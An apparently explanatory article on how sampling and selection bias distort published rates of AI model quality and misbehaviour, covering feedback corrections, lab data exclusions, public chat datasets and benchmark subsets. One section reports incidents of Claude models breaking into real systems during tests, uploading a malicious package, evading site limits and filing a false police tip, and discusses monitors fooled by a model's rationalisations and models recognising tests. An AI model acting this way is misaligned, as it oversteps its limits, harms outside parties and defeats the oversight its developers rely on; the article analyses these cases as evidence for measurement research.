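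Morandi and Viswanathan say an operator can get this guess from a dashboard. The operator assumes that quality is around 50% and sets k to the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. Putting that value into the equation above cancels the clicks and leaves q/(1−q) = 1, so the prior favours a quality of 50% whatever users clicked. The researchers say this isn't circular because the prior is wide enough to allow any quality between 30% and 70%. The procedure can't establish the initial level of quality, though it might still detect later changes if the operator sets k once and users' habits stay the same.

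Another limitation is that the researchers dropped the 49% of interactions that the clustering step left without a topic. They argue that forcing these interactions into topics would have made the estimates worse. On a live service, however, unusual failures could occur in conversations that resemble no others, and the final figure would not cover those conversations.

### A production case without a known answer

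Morandi and Viswanathan motivate their work with a production system whose quality was 34% according to raw feedback, while its "recovered true quality" was 83%. If differences between topics are ignored, the equation above shows that this gap would require dissatisfied users to be about 9.5 times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The 83% figure also falls outside the range of quality that they later call wider than is reasonable for any commercial product.

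Morandi and Viswanathan attribute the case to Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. This is a defensive publication, which puts an invention on public record so that nobody else can patent it. Its abstract describes a system for correcting feedback but gives no deployment or figures. Morandi and Viswanathan note that the filing lacked a public, reproducible experimental validation, and they leave confirmation on a production system with trusted labels to future work.

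The word "recovered" suggests that the 83% came from a correction, not from a count of satisfactory replies. If it came from the filing's core method, that is another reason to doubt it, because that method is the topic weighting whose intervals excluded the true value in all 50 simulations. The case illustrates how much a correction can change a number, but it isn't evidence that the raw feedback was wrong by 49 points.

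### Comparing models when users choose them

Even a complete log can give a misleading comparison of models if users choose which model they talk to. Suppose half of all users are experts and half are novices. Experts give model A an average of 60 points and model B 50, while novices give A 90 and B 80. If everyone rated both models, A would average 75 and B 65. But if 80% of A's users are experts and 80% of B's are novices, the logged averages are 66 for A and 74 for B, so B looks better even though both groups rate A higher.

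Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose adding two sources to the log. One is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The other is a simulator that reruns any model on stored prompts, which shows what each model would have written but not how users would have scored it. Their theorem is that the experiment and the simulator are together enough to find each model's true average score:

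$$\text{score of model } a \text{ on prompt } x = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim \text{simulator}(x,a)}\left[\,r^*(x,M)\,\right]$$

M is an output from the simulator, and r\*(x, M) is the average score that people in the experiment give M for prompt x. The model's overall score is the average of these scores over prompts.

The proof depends on who sees each output. The experiment assigns models at random, so the type of user is unrelated to the model. If the type of user also doesn't affect what the model writes in response to a given prompt, then it is unrelated to the output too. The people in the experiment who saw a given answer are then representative of everyone who sends that prompt, and their average score is what the whole group would give. In the log, people who saw the same answer had often chosen the model that wrote it, so their average can differ. The proof doesn't use the log, and a larger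 log can't replace the experiment.

In practice, a small experiment has scores for only a few outputs, so the analyst must predict the rest. A log with thousands of scored outputs can make those predictions less noisy. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using it, from ignoring it to relying on it entirely. One test used 20 summarisation systems on 48 difficult news articles, with an AI judge's scores as the basis for the ratings of four types of user. The measure was *regret*, the average score lost by recommending a system other than the best one for each article:

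| Logged scores | Experimental scores | Experiment only | Log only | Log and experiment pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when the experiment had only 20 scores, but with 200 scores the results were about as good without it. Making the log ten times larger barely improved the log-only method. The smaller gaps in the table mean little, because the experiment-only method never uses the log, and its drop from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew presumably comes from random resampling.

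Across 48 settings, pooling the log and the experiment had the lowest regret on average, 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting. Regret was 7.9% above the best method's with the log alone and 8.8% above with the experiment alone. Users' choices of model therefore made recommendations only modestly worse in this test, which fits the survey evidence that biased data can still rank things well. When estimating each system's average score, the log-only method had a typical error of 4.8 points on a 100-point scale. A correction based on 800 experimental scores reduced this to 3.1 points.

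A second test, on software patches written by AI agents, shows that how much a log helps depends on what it recorded. One method used the log only to learn a compact description of each patch, then fitted the scores from the experiment. It was among the best methods when the score depended on qualities such as the patch's size and focus. When the score depended mainly on whether the patch fixed the bug, methods that used the logged scores directly did better, because the description contained little information about whether the fix worked.

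The outputs in both tests were real, but Jin and Syrgkanis built the logs and experiments by resampling those outputs. They recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial. Their theorem covers only single replies. In a longer conversation, a user's reactions affect what the model writes next, which breaks the assumption that the type of user has no effect on the output.

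Another assumption is that the experiment's prompts come from the target population, which brings back the original sampling problem. Assigning models at random among volunteers gives a fair comparison for volunteers, who may ask for different things from everyone else. When a grader judges a behaviour from the transcript alone, users' tastes no longer affect the score, and the choice of prompts becomes the main concern.

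### What the log can check

Each repair replaces the claim that the labelled data are representative with another claim:

| Repair | What has to be true | Whether the log alone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | The judge makes the same average error on labelled and unlabelled conversations | No, since the unlabelled errors are unknown |
| Doubly robust estimation | Recorded features account for the link between being rated and the rating | No, though it can show that some recorded features matter |
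| Bayesian feedback correction | The assumed click rates are close to the real ones | No, since different rates fit the same clicks |
| Experiment and simulator | Assignment is random, replays are faithful, scores mean the same thing everywhere, users don't affect outputs except through the prompt, and the prompts are representative | Only in part, by comparing replays with stored replies |

Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2008 theorem by Geert Molenberghs and others about models in which the missing values affect what goes missing. For every such model, there is another that fits the observed data equally well without that effect. The two models can imply different averages, and no test on the observed data can show which is right.

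In the feedback simulation, Morandi and Viswanathan compared how well their models predicted held-out click counts. The informed model scored −133.6 and topic weighting −134.7, a difference within the margin of error. Yet the informed model missed the true quality by 8 points, while topic weighting missed it by 26. The researchers warn against choosing a bias correction by how well it fits the feedback.

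They suggest two checks. The first is to divide the topics more finely and see whether the estimate changes, which can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. The second is to compare the estimate with a small set of conversations that people have graded for quality. This works if the set is a random sample of all traffic, and 400 correctly graded conversations would estimate the true quality to within about 5 points. The informed model's interval was about 20 points either way, so a company that can run this check doesn't need the correction to estimate overall quality.

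## Which conversations reach a lab's measurements

A company can check a correction against a random sample of its traffic only if it holds that traffic and is allowed to read it. In practice, labs measure a subset of their traffic. Their papers often list what they left out, for reasons ranging from business contracts to software limitations.

### From a chat window to a percentage

Suppose an accountant uploads a spreadsheet to ChatGPT and asks it to check the totals. The model replies that it recalculated every column, but it recalculated only two. OpenAI tracks behaviour much like this, which it describes as deceiving the user about tool use. We can tell from Williams and colleagues' data statement whether this reply could have entered their main figures.

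The researchers left out conversations held through ChatGPT Enterprise or through companies' own software using OpenAI's API, as well as the coding product Codex and everything OpenAI's own employees typed. These exclusions can push a measured rate in either direction. People presumably confide in a chatbot less at work than at home, so leaving out businesses probably raises the measured share of conversations about emotional distress. Misbehaviour by agents is more likely to be undercounted, because a tool that edits files and runs commands has more chances to misbehave than a chatbot.

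Some business customers also have zero-retention terms, under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies after answering. Nobody can grade those conversations later, even after learning that something went wrong.

Suppose instead that the accountant has a personal account. The study includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes Temporary Chats, which people use when they don't want a conversation kept in their history. People probably use that mode more for medical worries, or for requests they suspect the model should refuse. Excluding those chats would then lower the measured rate of disallowed content. The effect of the data-sharing setting is harder to guess, because people who switch it off to protect clients' secrets may use the model quite differently from people who switch it off on principle.

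The attached spreadsheet would rule the conversation out anyway, because Williams and colleagues excluded every conversation with a file attachment, which their pipeline couldn't process. This exclusion probably lowers the measured rate of lying about checking a file, since a model has fewer opportunities to do so when nobody has uploaded one. It could raise or lower the measured rate of flattery.

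Even if the accountant pasted the numbers in as text, the study would exclude the conversation unless it involved one of the GPT-5 series "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. OpenAI's software then removes names and other identifying details. This keeps the conversation in the data but could hide some failures from a grader, such as a reply that reveals a private person's address.

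Finally, the pipeline picks user messages at random from those that remain, and the grader labels only the replies to those messages. A chat with 40 user messages is therefore 40 times as likely to supply a graded reply as a chat with one, which is the correct weighting for measuring a rate per reply. If the accountant's conversation had the false claim in its third reply but only the twelfth was graded, it would count as one clean reply.

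OpenAI could count the conversations excluded at most of these steps without reading them. Once its software can handle attachments, it could also compare misbehaviour rates in conversations with and without them. No lab appears to have published how much each exclusion shifts its rates, so the directions of the shifts given here are informed guesses.

### How much an exclusion can matter

The size of an excluded group limits the harm it can do to an estimate. Write p for the true prevalence, p_log for the rate among eligible conversations, and w_j and p_j for the share of all traffic in excluded group j and the rate inside it. Then

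$$p = p_{\text{log}} + \sum_j w_j\,(p_j - p_{\text{log}})$$

This is Little's version of the bias, split up by reason for exclusion. Suppose that on the invented service only 40% of conversations are eligible, and 10% of those contain a false report of finished work:

| Excluded group | Share of all traffic | Rate of false reports | Change to the overall rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and API | 45% | 8% | −0.9 |
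| Data sharing switched off | 10% | 12% | +0.2 |
| Temporary chats | 5% | 20% | +0.5 |

The true prevalence is 9.8%, so the study would be off by only 0.2 points even though it leaves out most of the traffic. The company can't assume the error will always be this small, but it can use the group sizes to calculate a limit on the error. Temporary chats make up 5% of traffic, so even if every one of them contained a false report, they would raise the overall rate by at most 4.5 points.

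Those limits are much less comforting for rare behaviours. Suppose the model deletes a file without permission in 1 in 10,000 eligible conversations and 1 in 100 business ones, because business customers are the ones who give it access to files. If the other groups resemble the eligible conversations, the true rate is about 46 times the measured one. How much an exclusion matters therefore depends on how much opportunity the excluded group gives the model to misbehave in that way, as well as on the group's size.

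### Complaints as a source of categories

Complaints and ratings filter conversations far more severely than a privacy setting does. Morandi and Viswanathan say that users often give explicit feedback on less than a few percent of interactions, and that most of it comes from very satisfied or very dissatisfied users. A failure rate calculated from this feedback is likely to be too high, and the simulations in the previous section showed how hard it is to correct.

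In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied a coding agent that thousands of developers use through an extension to their code editor. The researchers read hundreds of sessions that users had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories: ignoring instructions, making changes nobody requested, getting stuck in loops, and repeatedly misusing tools. They then wrote AI classifiers for these categories and ran them on 10% of each day's traffic, about 8,000 sessions. For a historical baseline, they drew about 42,800 sessions at random from five consecutive weeks.

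The classifiers flagged 29.2% of the baseline sessions, 16% for ignored instructions and 14% for misused tools, with some sessions in more than one category. The sample size gives the usual margin of error of about 0.4 points. If the engineers chose them at random, 8,000 sessions from a single day would give a margin of about one point, which is small enough to detect most changes that matter. If a log also held 10% of sessions but was 1.5 times as likely to record a session with misbehaviour as one without, 38% of its sessions would be flagged.

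Classifier error is a bigger problem here than sampling error. The researchers required their classifiers to have a *precision* of at least 80%, meaning that at least four in five flags are correct. At exactly 80%, about 10,000 of the flagged sessions would be real cases, or 23% of all sessions. If the classifiers also missed cases, the true prevalence would be higher. It would be 39% if they caught 60% of real cases.

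Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is in the data used to measure it. A loop detector might catch 80% of real loops and wrongly flag 4% of other sessions. On a test set where one session in six contains a loop, its precision would be 80%. In traffic where only 1.6% of sessions contain one, it would flag 5.2% of sessions, the same share as in the Meta study, and only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. The Meta researchers may have tested on a realistic mix, but readers can't apply a precision figure to traffic without knowing the mix in the test set.

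Starting from dislikes also limits the categories. A developer who never notices that the agent skipped a test has no reason to click "Dislike", so that kind of failure might never become a category. The 29% covers only kinds of misbehaviour that annoyed at least one person.

Nanda and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of sessions against 18.7%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%). Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, but they could partly reflect the work each model received, if developers saved their harder tasks for Opus.

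### Four published figures side by side

OpenAI's mental health estimates, the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, the ChatGPT simulation study and the Meta study all report how often something happens in real use. They chose their conversations quite differently:

| Published rate | Population | Amount examined | Grader | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Not given | OpenAI's own detection methods | Described as an initial estimate |
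| Sharma and colleagues: under 0.1% of conversations carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs | Consumer conversations with Claude | 1.5 million conversations | AI model | May miss patterns that span several chats |
| Williams and colleagues: 35.2 replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4 show calculator hacking | Eligible ChatGPT conversations with Thinking models | About 1.3 million conversations across four deployments | GPT-5 Thinking | One standard error, for sampling only |
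| Nanda and colleagues: 29.2% of sessions show misbehaviour | All sessions with one coding agent over five weeks | About 42,800 sessions | AI classifiers | Precision of at least 80%; no interval on the rate |

The smallest sample in the table is perhaps the most representative of its target population, because the researchers drew it at random from all the sessions of one product. But that population is also the narrowest. It covers only one company's users of one coding agent, so the result is not an estimate of how often coding agents in general misbehave.

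If ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week, the ChatGPT study graded roughly one reply in 400,000 over the months it covers. The share of all ChatGPT conversations that were eligible for the sample matters far more, and it can't be worked out from the figure of 1.3 million conversations alone.

A larger sample helps more when the behaviour is rare. Before GPT-5.4's production results were available, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 random replies with no cases, provided the grader would catch every case. The prediction covered only ChatGPT traffic, so a behaviour that appeared only in Codex could be far more common without contradicting it.

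For OpenAI's mental health figures, grader error is probably a bigger concern than the sample. A false positive rate of 0.05% per user would account for most of the reported 0.07%. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the numbers significantly.

Meta's rate is more than 800 times the rate for calculator hacking, but the gap is very weak evidence about which product behaves better. Meta's figure covers whole coding sessions and includes ordinary incompetence, while the ChatGPT figure covers single replies that show one unusual kind of deception.

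### How public collections recruited their users

Researchers outside the labs usually can't use production logs, so many turn to public collections of conversations. These have their own selection biases, which come from how each collection attracted people.

WildChat's creators put a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and asked users to agree that their conversations could be collected and published. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models and needed no account. It therefore attracted people who knew Hugging Face, didn't want to pay, or preferred to be anonymous. Those who preferred anonymity may be more likely to ask for sexual or otherwise disallowed content, so a misbehaviour rate measured in WildChat could easily overstate the rate in ordinary ChatGPT use.

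LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare different models' answers. Many visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. People testing a model ask riddles and try to provoke it, which should raise the rate of some failures. They are much less likely to return every evening for advice about a marriage, so the collection probably contains too little of the dependence that Sharma and colleagues were looking for.

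Collections of shared links, such as ShareGPT, contain finished conversations that somebody read and thought worth showing to others, whereas WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M recorded conversations as people had them. If people share one in 1,000 ordinary conversations and one in 20 bizarre ones, a bizarre conversation is 50 times as likely to be recorded. A bizarre behaviour that occurs in 1% of all conversations would then appear in about 34% of shared ones. Weighting by country or topic would do little to correct this kind of selection.

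Evidence on how far these collections differ from ordinary traffic is mostly indirect. Williams and colleagues found that simulations starting from WildChat conversations predicted ChatGPT's misbehaviour less well than those starting from production data, though the WildChat simulations were still informative. This result is encouraging for outside auditors, but it covers only one collection and one product.

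### Incidents that sat in the records for months

Exclusions cause a different problem when a lab is searching for serious incidents, because a single overlooked batch of transcripts may hold the only case. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises, cybersecurity tests in which a model attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic explained in a September alignment assessment how it found the incidents and why it had overlooked one.

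Survey statisticians call the list from which they select units a *sampling frame*. Anthropic's frame was a set of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent searched them and found three incidents. Other tests had also had internet access, but staff found those transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The newly found transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. A more careful search of the original 141,000 would have missed it because it was outside the frame.

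Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Random sampling would almost certainly have missed these incidents. The four incidents consisted of seven test runs, so a random million of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. A targeted search was the right method, but its result depends on how reliably it recognises an incident. Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that it is reliable. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the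 time, and Anthropic presumably designed this one with the known incidents in mind.

A test of Anthropic's new offline monitors, which check a model's written reasoning after it has acted, found that they would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this as true. The monitors caught the other incidents, and Anthropic's separate live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. Still, an offline monitor of this kind is least sensitive when a model rationalises most convincingly, so a drop in flags could mean either that the model is behaving better or that its rationalisations have become more convincing.

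Reassuring results can also be limited in scope. In its August 31 update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that monitors had found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to reach resources it should not. This finding covers only recent internal evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, so it is not evidence about tests run elsewhere.

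*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, describes further cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

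IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send a police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

These cases show that Claude does such things, but not how often. Anthropic describes the ones it has identified "to date", and they come from evaluations and internal use, so they give no rate for customers. Williams and colleagues' main analysis excludes employee traffic, and evaluation runs are not user conversations, so an equivalent study of Claude's consumer chats would probably have contained none of the October cases.

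*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites but removes the conditions in which the behaviour occurred. If Anthropic finds fewer such actions in its evaluations in 2027, the drop alone won't show that Claude has become more careful.

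### What a quiet monitor can show

Labs also publish rates from monitoring their models at work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions and clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002%. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce many in one task. If a task takes 1,000 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of such an attempt, about 10% of tasks will contain at least one. The attempts may well cluster in a few tasks, which would make the rate per task lower.

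Very low rates like these support broader arguments about safety only if the monitors would have detected a problem. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on Anthropic's own alignment assessment. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

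METR had already raised that problem in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the assessment might be less sensitive if the model knew it was being tested (METR, 2026). If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the test transcripts are unrepresentative, however many a lab collects.

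Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

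As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer gives a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and then a year of monitoring finds nothing. If the monitors had a 90% chance of noticing such a problem, the observer should lower the estimate to about 1%. If they had only a 30% chance, the estimate should fall to about 7%. Reading more transcripts with the same monitors may not lower it much further, because a model that can persuade a monitor to overlook a problem once can probably do it again.

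Sometimes a monitor raises no flags because it isn't running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons. The Risk Report also has a section on a case that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists as an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". A chart of flags over time would show none for unmonitored activity, so it would look the same as a chart of good behaviour unless it also showed how much activity the monitors had covered.

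METR's review also relied on selected material. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version probably got too favourable an impression.

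For the four break-ins, METR has negotiated much broader access. The agreement Anthropic announced in September gives METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. With this access, METR can look for transcripts that Anthropic's own searches left out, as they did by accident in August.

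## Benchmarks and leaderboards as samples of tasks

Most published scores for AI models come from benchmarks, not from logged conversations. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. The evaluator can see every question, with none hidden by privacy settings or business contracts. But people rarely care about the questions themselves, and a score that is exact for the benchmark may be a poor estimate of how the model performs on anything else.

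### Two populations behind one score

NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the US standards agency's guidance on benchmark statistics, distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the benchmark's questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one percentage without saying which they mean.

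Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be the same percentage but have different margins of error. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 questions right and would give the same answers if asked again. Its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, because the evaluator has graded the entire population of questions. For generalized accuracy, the 500 questions are only a sample, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

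That margin of 3.5 points holds only if the 500 questions are a random sample from the wider universe. Such a sample is rarely possible, because there is no list of all the possible questions or tasks. Benchmark builders write questions themselves or collect what they can find, so a benchmark is a convenience sample of real tasks. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 observes that 90% on a benchmark rarely means success on 90% of the tasks it is named after, partly because benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check automatically.

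Suppose a coding model succeeds at 90% of the tasks that an automatic test can check and 50% of all others, and that 30% of developers' real tasks are checkable. Its true success rate on real tasks is 62%. A benchmark of 1,000 checkable tasks would estimate the rate at 90%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. That estimate is 28 points too high, which is about the typical error of an estimate from three real tasks drawn at random.

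Calculating the effective sample size of three requires the success rate on uncheckable tasks, which nobody knows for a real benchmark. The population size N is usually unknown too, and people could reasonably disagree about how to count it. For example, a bug that a thousand developers run into could count once or a thousand times. Until someone defines the population, the sampling fraction and the data defect correlation are undefined, so the benchmark has no effective sample size for claims about real work. A company could fix this for its own customers by drawing tasks at random from their requests, but it would then have a direct estimate and need the benchmark less.

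### Clever subsets and random ones

Claims about the benchmark itself are much easier to check, because the full benchmark is a population of known size and anyone willing to pay can score all of it. Testing one model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, can cost $9,337, according to a figure cited by Kawano and colleagues. Evaluators therefore often use a subset of the questions to estimate the full score. Researchers can measure the error of that estimate by scoring the whole benchmark, then work out how many randomly chosen questions would give an equally accurate one.

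Several methods are meant to improve on random selection by using earlier models' answers to choose questions. Anchor Points groups questions on which those models behaved alike and picks one from each group. tinyBenchmarks does something similar after estimating each question's difficulty. Many methods then use regression to predict a new model's full score from its answers to the chosen questions.

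Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. In one test, the new models came from the same mix as the earlier ones. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and had to predict the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a lab releases a better model. The table gives the average error in points:

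| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random questions with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks (GP-IRT version) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
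| Random questions with predictions corrected (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression worked well on similar models, where it could make 50 questions as informative as about 150 random ones. The choice of questions mattered much less, since searching through 10,000 subsets barely improved on picking a subset at random.

On stronger models, the same regression methods failed badly. Going from 50 questions to 200 cut the error of the best-subset method only from 12.8 points to 11.1, while the error of the plain average more than halved. Because the best-subset method's error hardly shrank with more data, it was mostly bias. By a rough calculation, its estimate from 200 questions was about as accurate as one from nine random questions. The regression had been fitted to weak models, and the relationship between their answers to a few questions and their full scores did not hold for better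 models.

AIPW avoids this problem because it works like prediction-powered inference, with predictions based on the earlier models' answers instead of an AI judge's scores. With 50 questions, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for stronger models, though its error was only about 13% smaller. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, but their results for similar models don't quite support this. The average error was 3.3 points with 100 random questions and 2.7 points with the best method and 50 questions. Still, the plain average is clearly the safer choice for a new model that may be better than its predecessors.

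Often an evaluator only needs to know which of two models is better. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how far apart two models' full scores must be before a subset of questions ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the gap had to be 20 points when the questions were chosen at random and 12.5 when they were chosen by tinyBenchmarks. With 500 questions, a gap of 2 points was enough for both methods. Random selection became competitive at about 250 questions on the larger benchmarks, so choosing questions carefully helps mainly when the subset is tiny and the models are far apart. Among 32 models of similar size, half of all pairs scored within 5 points of each other on a harder version of MMLU, which is too close for any method to rank them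 reliably with 25 questions.

A subset can also rank models well while getting their scores wrong. With 100 questions from the harder test, Anchor Points had a larger average error than random selection but could separate models that were closer together. If a subset makes every model look 5 points better, the order doesn't change, just as the Facebook vaccine survey could rank states while overstating uptake in all of them. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* presents a 2026 method that picks mostly questions of medium difficulty. The raw average on these questions would not estimate the full score, so the result depends on the regression and on how much new models resemble old ones.

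### Questions chosen because models failed them

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, selected questions by the outcome they wanted to measure. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote slightly altered versions and kept only those that at least one of seven models failed.

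Keeping only the questions that models miss raises the measured failure rate. Suppose a team writes 100,000 easy questions and a panel of models misses 2,000 of them. A newer model fails 5% of those 2,000 and 0.1% of the rest, for a total of 198 failures, or about 0.2%. On a benchmark made up of only the 2,000, its failure rate would be 5%, about 25 times its rate on the full set. Nobody can calculate the exaggeration for the real benchmark, because the researchers wrote its questions to fit categories based partly on widely shared examples of AI mistakes, not on a random sample of what people ask.

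Some questions probably passed the filter by luck. Five models with four tries each give 20 answers per question. If every answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 18% of questions will produce at least one mistake. On a retest, each answer to those questions would again have only a 1% chance of being wrong.

Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so chance failures by those 16 can't have affected which questions were chosen. But newer models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses. Fifteen of the 18 failed the same version of one spatial puzzle, though the models had little trouble with the other three versions. The make-up of the panel may matter too, since it ended up with three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If models from one company tend to fail the same questions,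 the filter was harder on Google's and Anthropic's models, which might help explain why OpenAI's models took the top two places.

The human score has the opposite bias. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three of them solved, so the human score on the remaining questions could not be below 75%. People scored 80.3% before this filter and later quality checks, and 90.8% after them. Both filters favoured people over models, yet the top five models still got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

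The benchmark's main measure is stricter, requiring a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each. The top five models averaged 85.8%. Even a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each try would get all 16 answers right only 85% of the time. The results are good evidence that leading models still make elementary mistakes, particularly with images, and that some are more consistent than others on questions of this kind. They don't show how often a model will get an ordinary easy question wrong, and Kelly and colleagues say the benchmark is not a uniform sample of everyday queries.

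### Ten thousand attempts worth two

Dependence between questions is a different problem from selection bias. Like replies from one conversation, questions about the same document or built from the same template tend to be right or wrong together, so the usual margin is too narrow even when the estimate is unbiased. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with Leslie Kish's *design effect* for clusters:

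$$D = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Here m is the number of questions in each cluster and r is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how much more alike two results from the same cluster are than two results from different clusters. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 20 on each of 50 documents, and r is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The questions then provide about as much information as 208 independent ones, and the correct margin of error is 2.2 times the usual one. An analyst can estimate r from the graded answers, but estimating the data defect correlation requires information from outside the sample.

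In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation (r) between results on questions in the same family was only about 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. At that level, 544 questions give about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. Kelly and colleagues allow for this clustering in their intervals, so the best model's single-try score has a margin of error of 1.5 points instead of the 1.2 that the usual formula would give. Neither margin includes error from filtering the questions.

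Dependence is much stronger when a model attempts the same problem repeatedly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed records of two Llama 3 models that had made 10,000 attempts at each problem from two mathematics benchmarks. The intraclass correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61. For n attempts at one problem, the effective number is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

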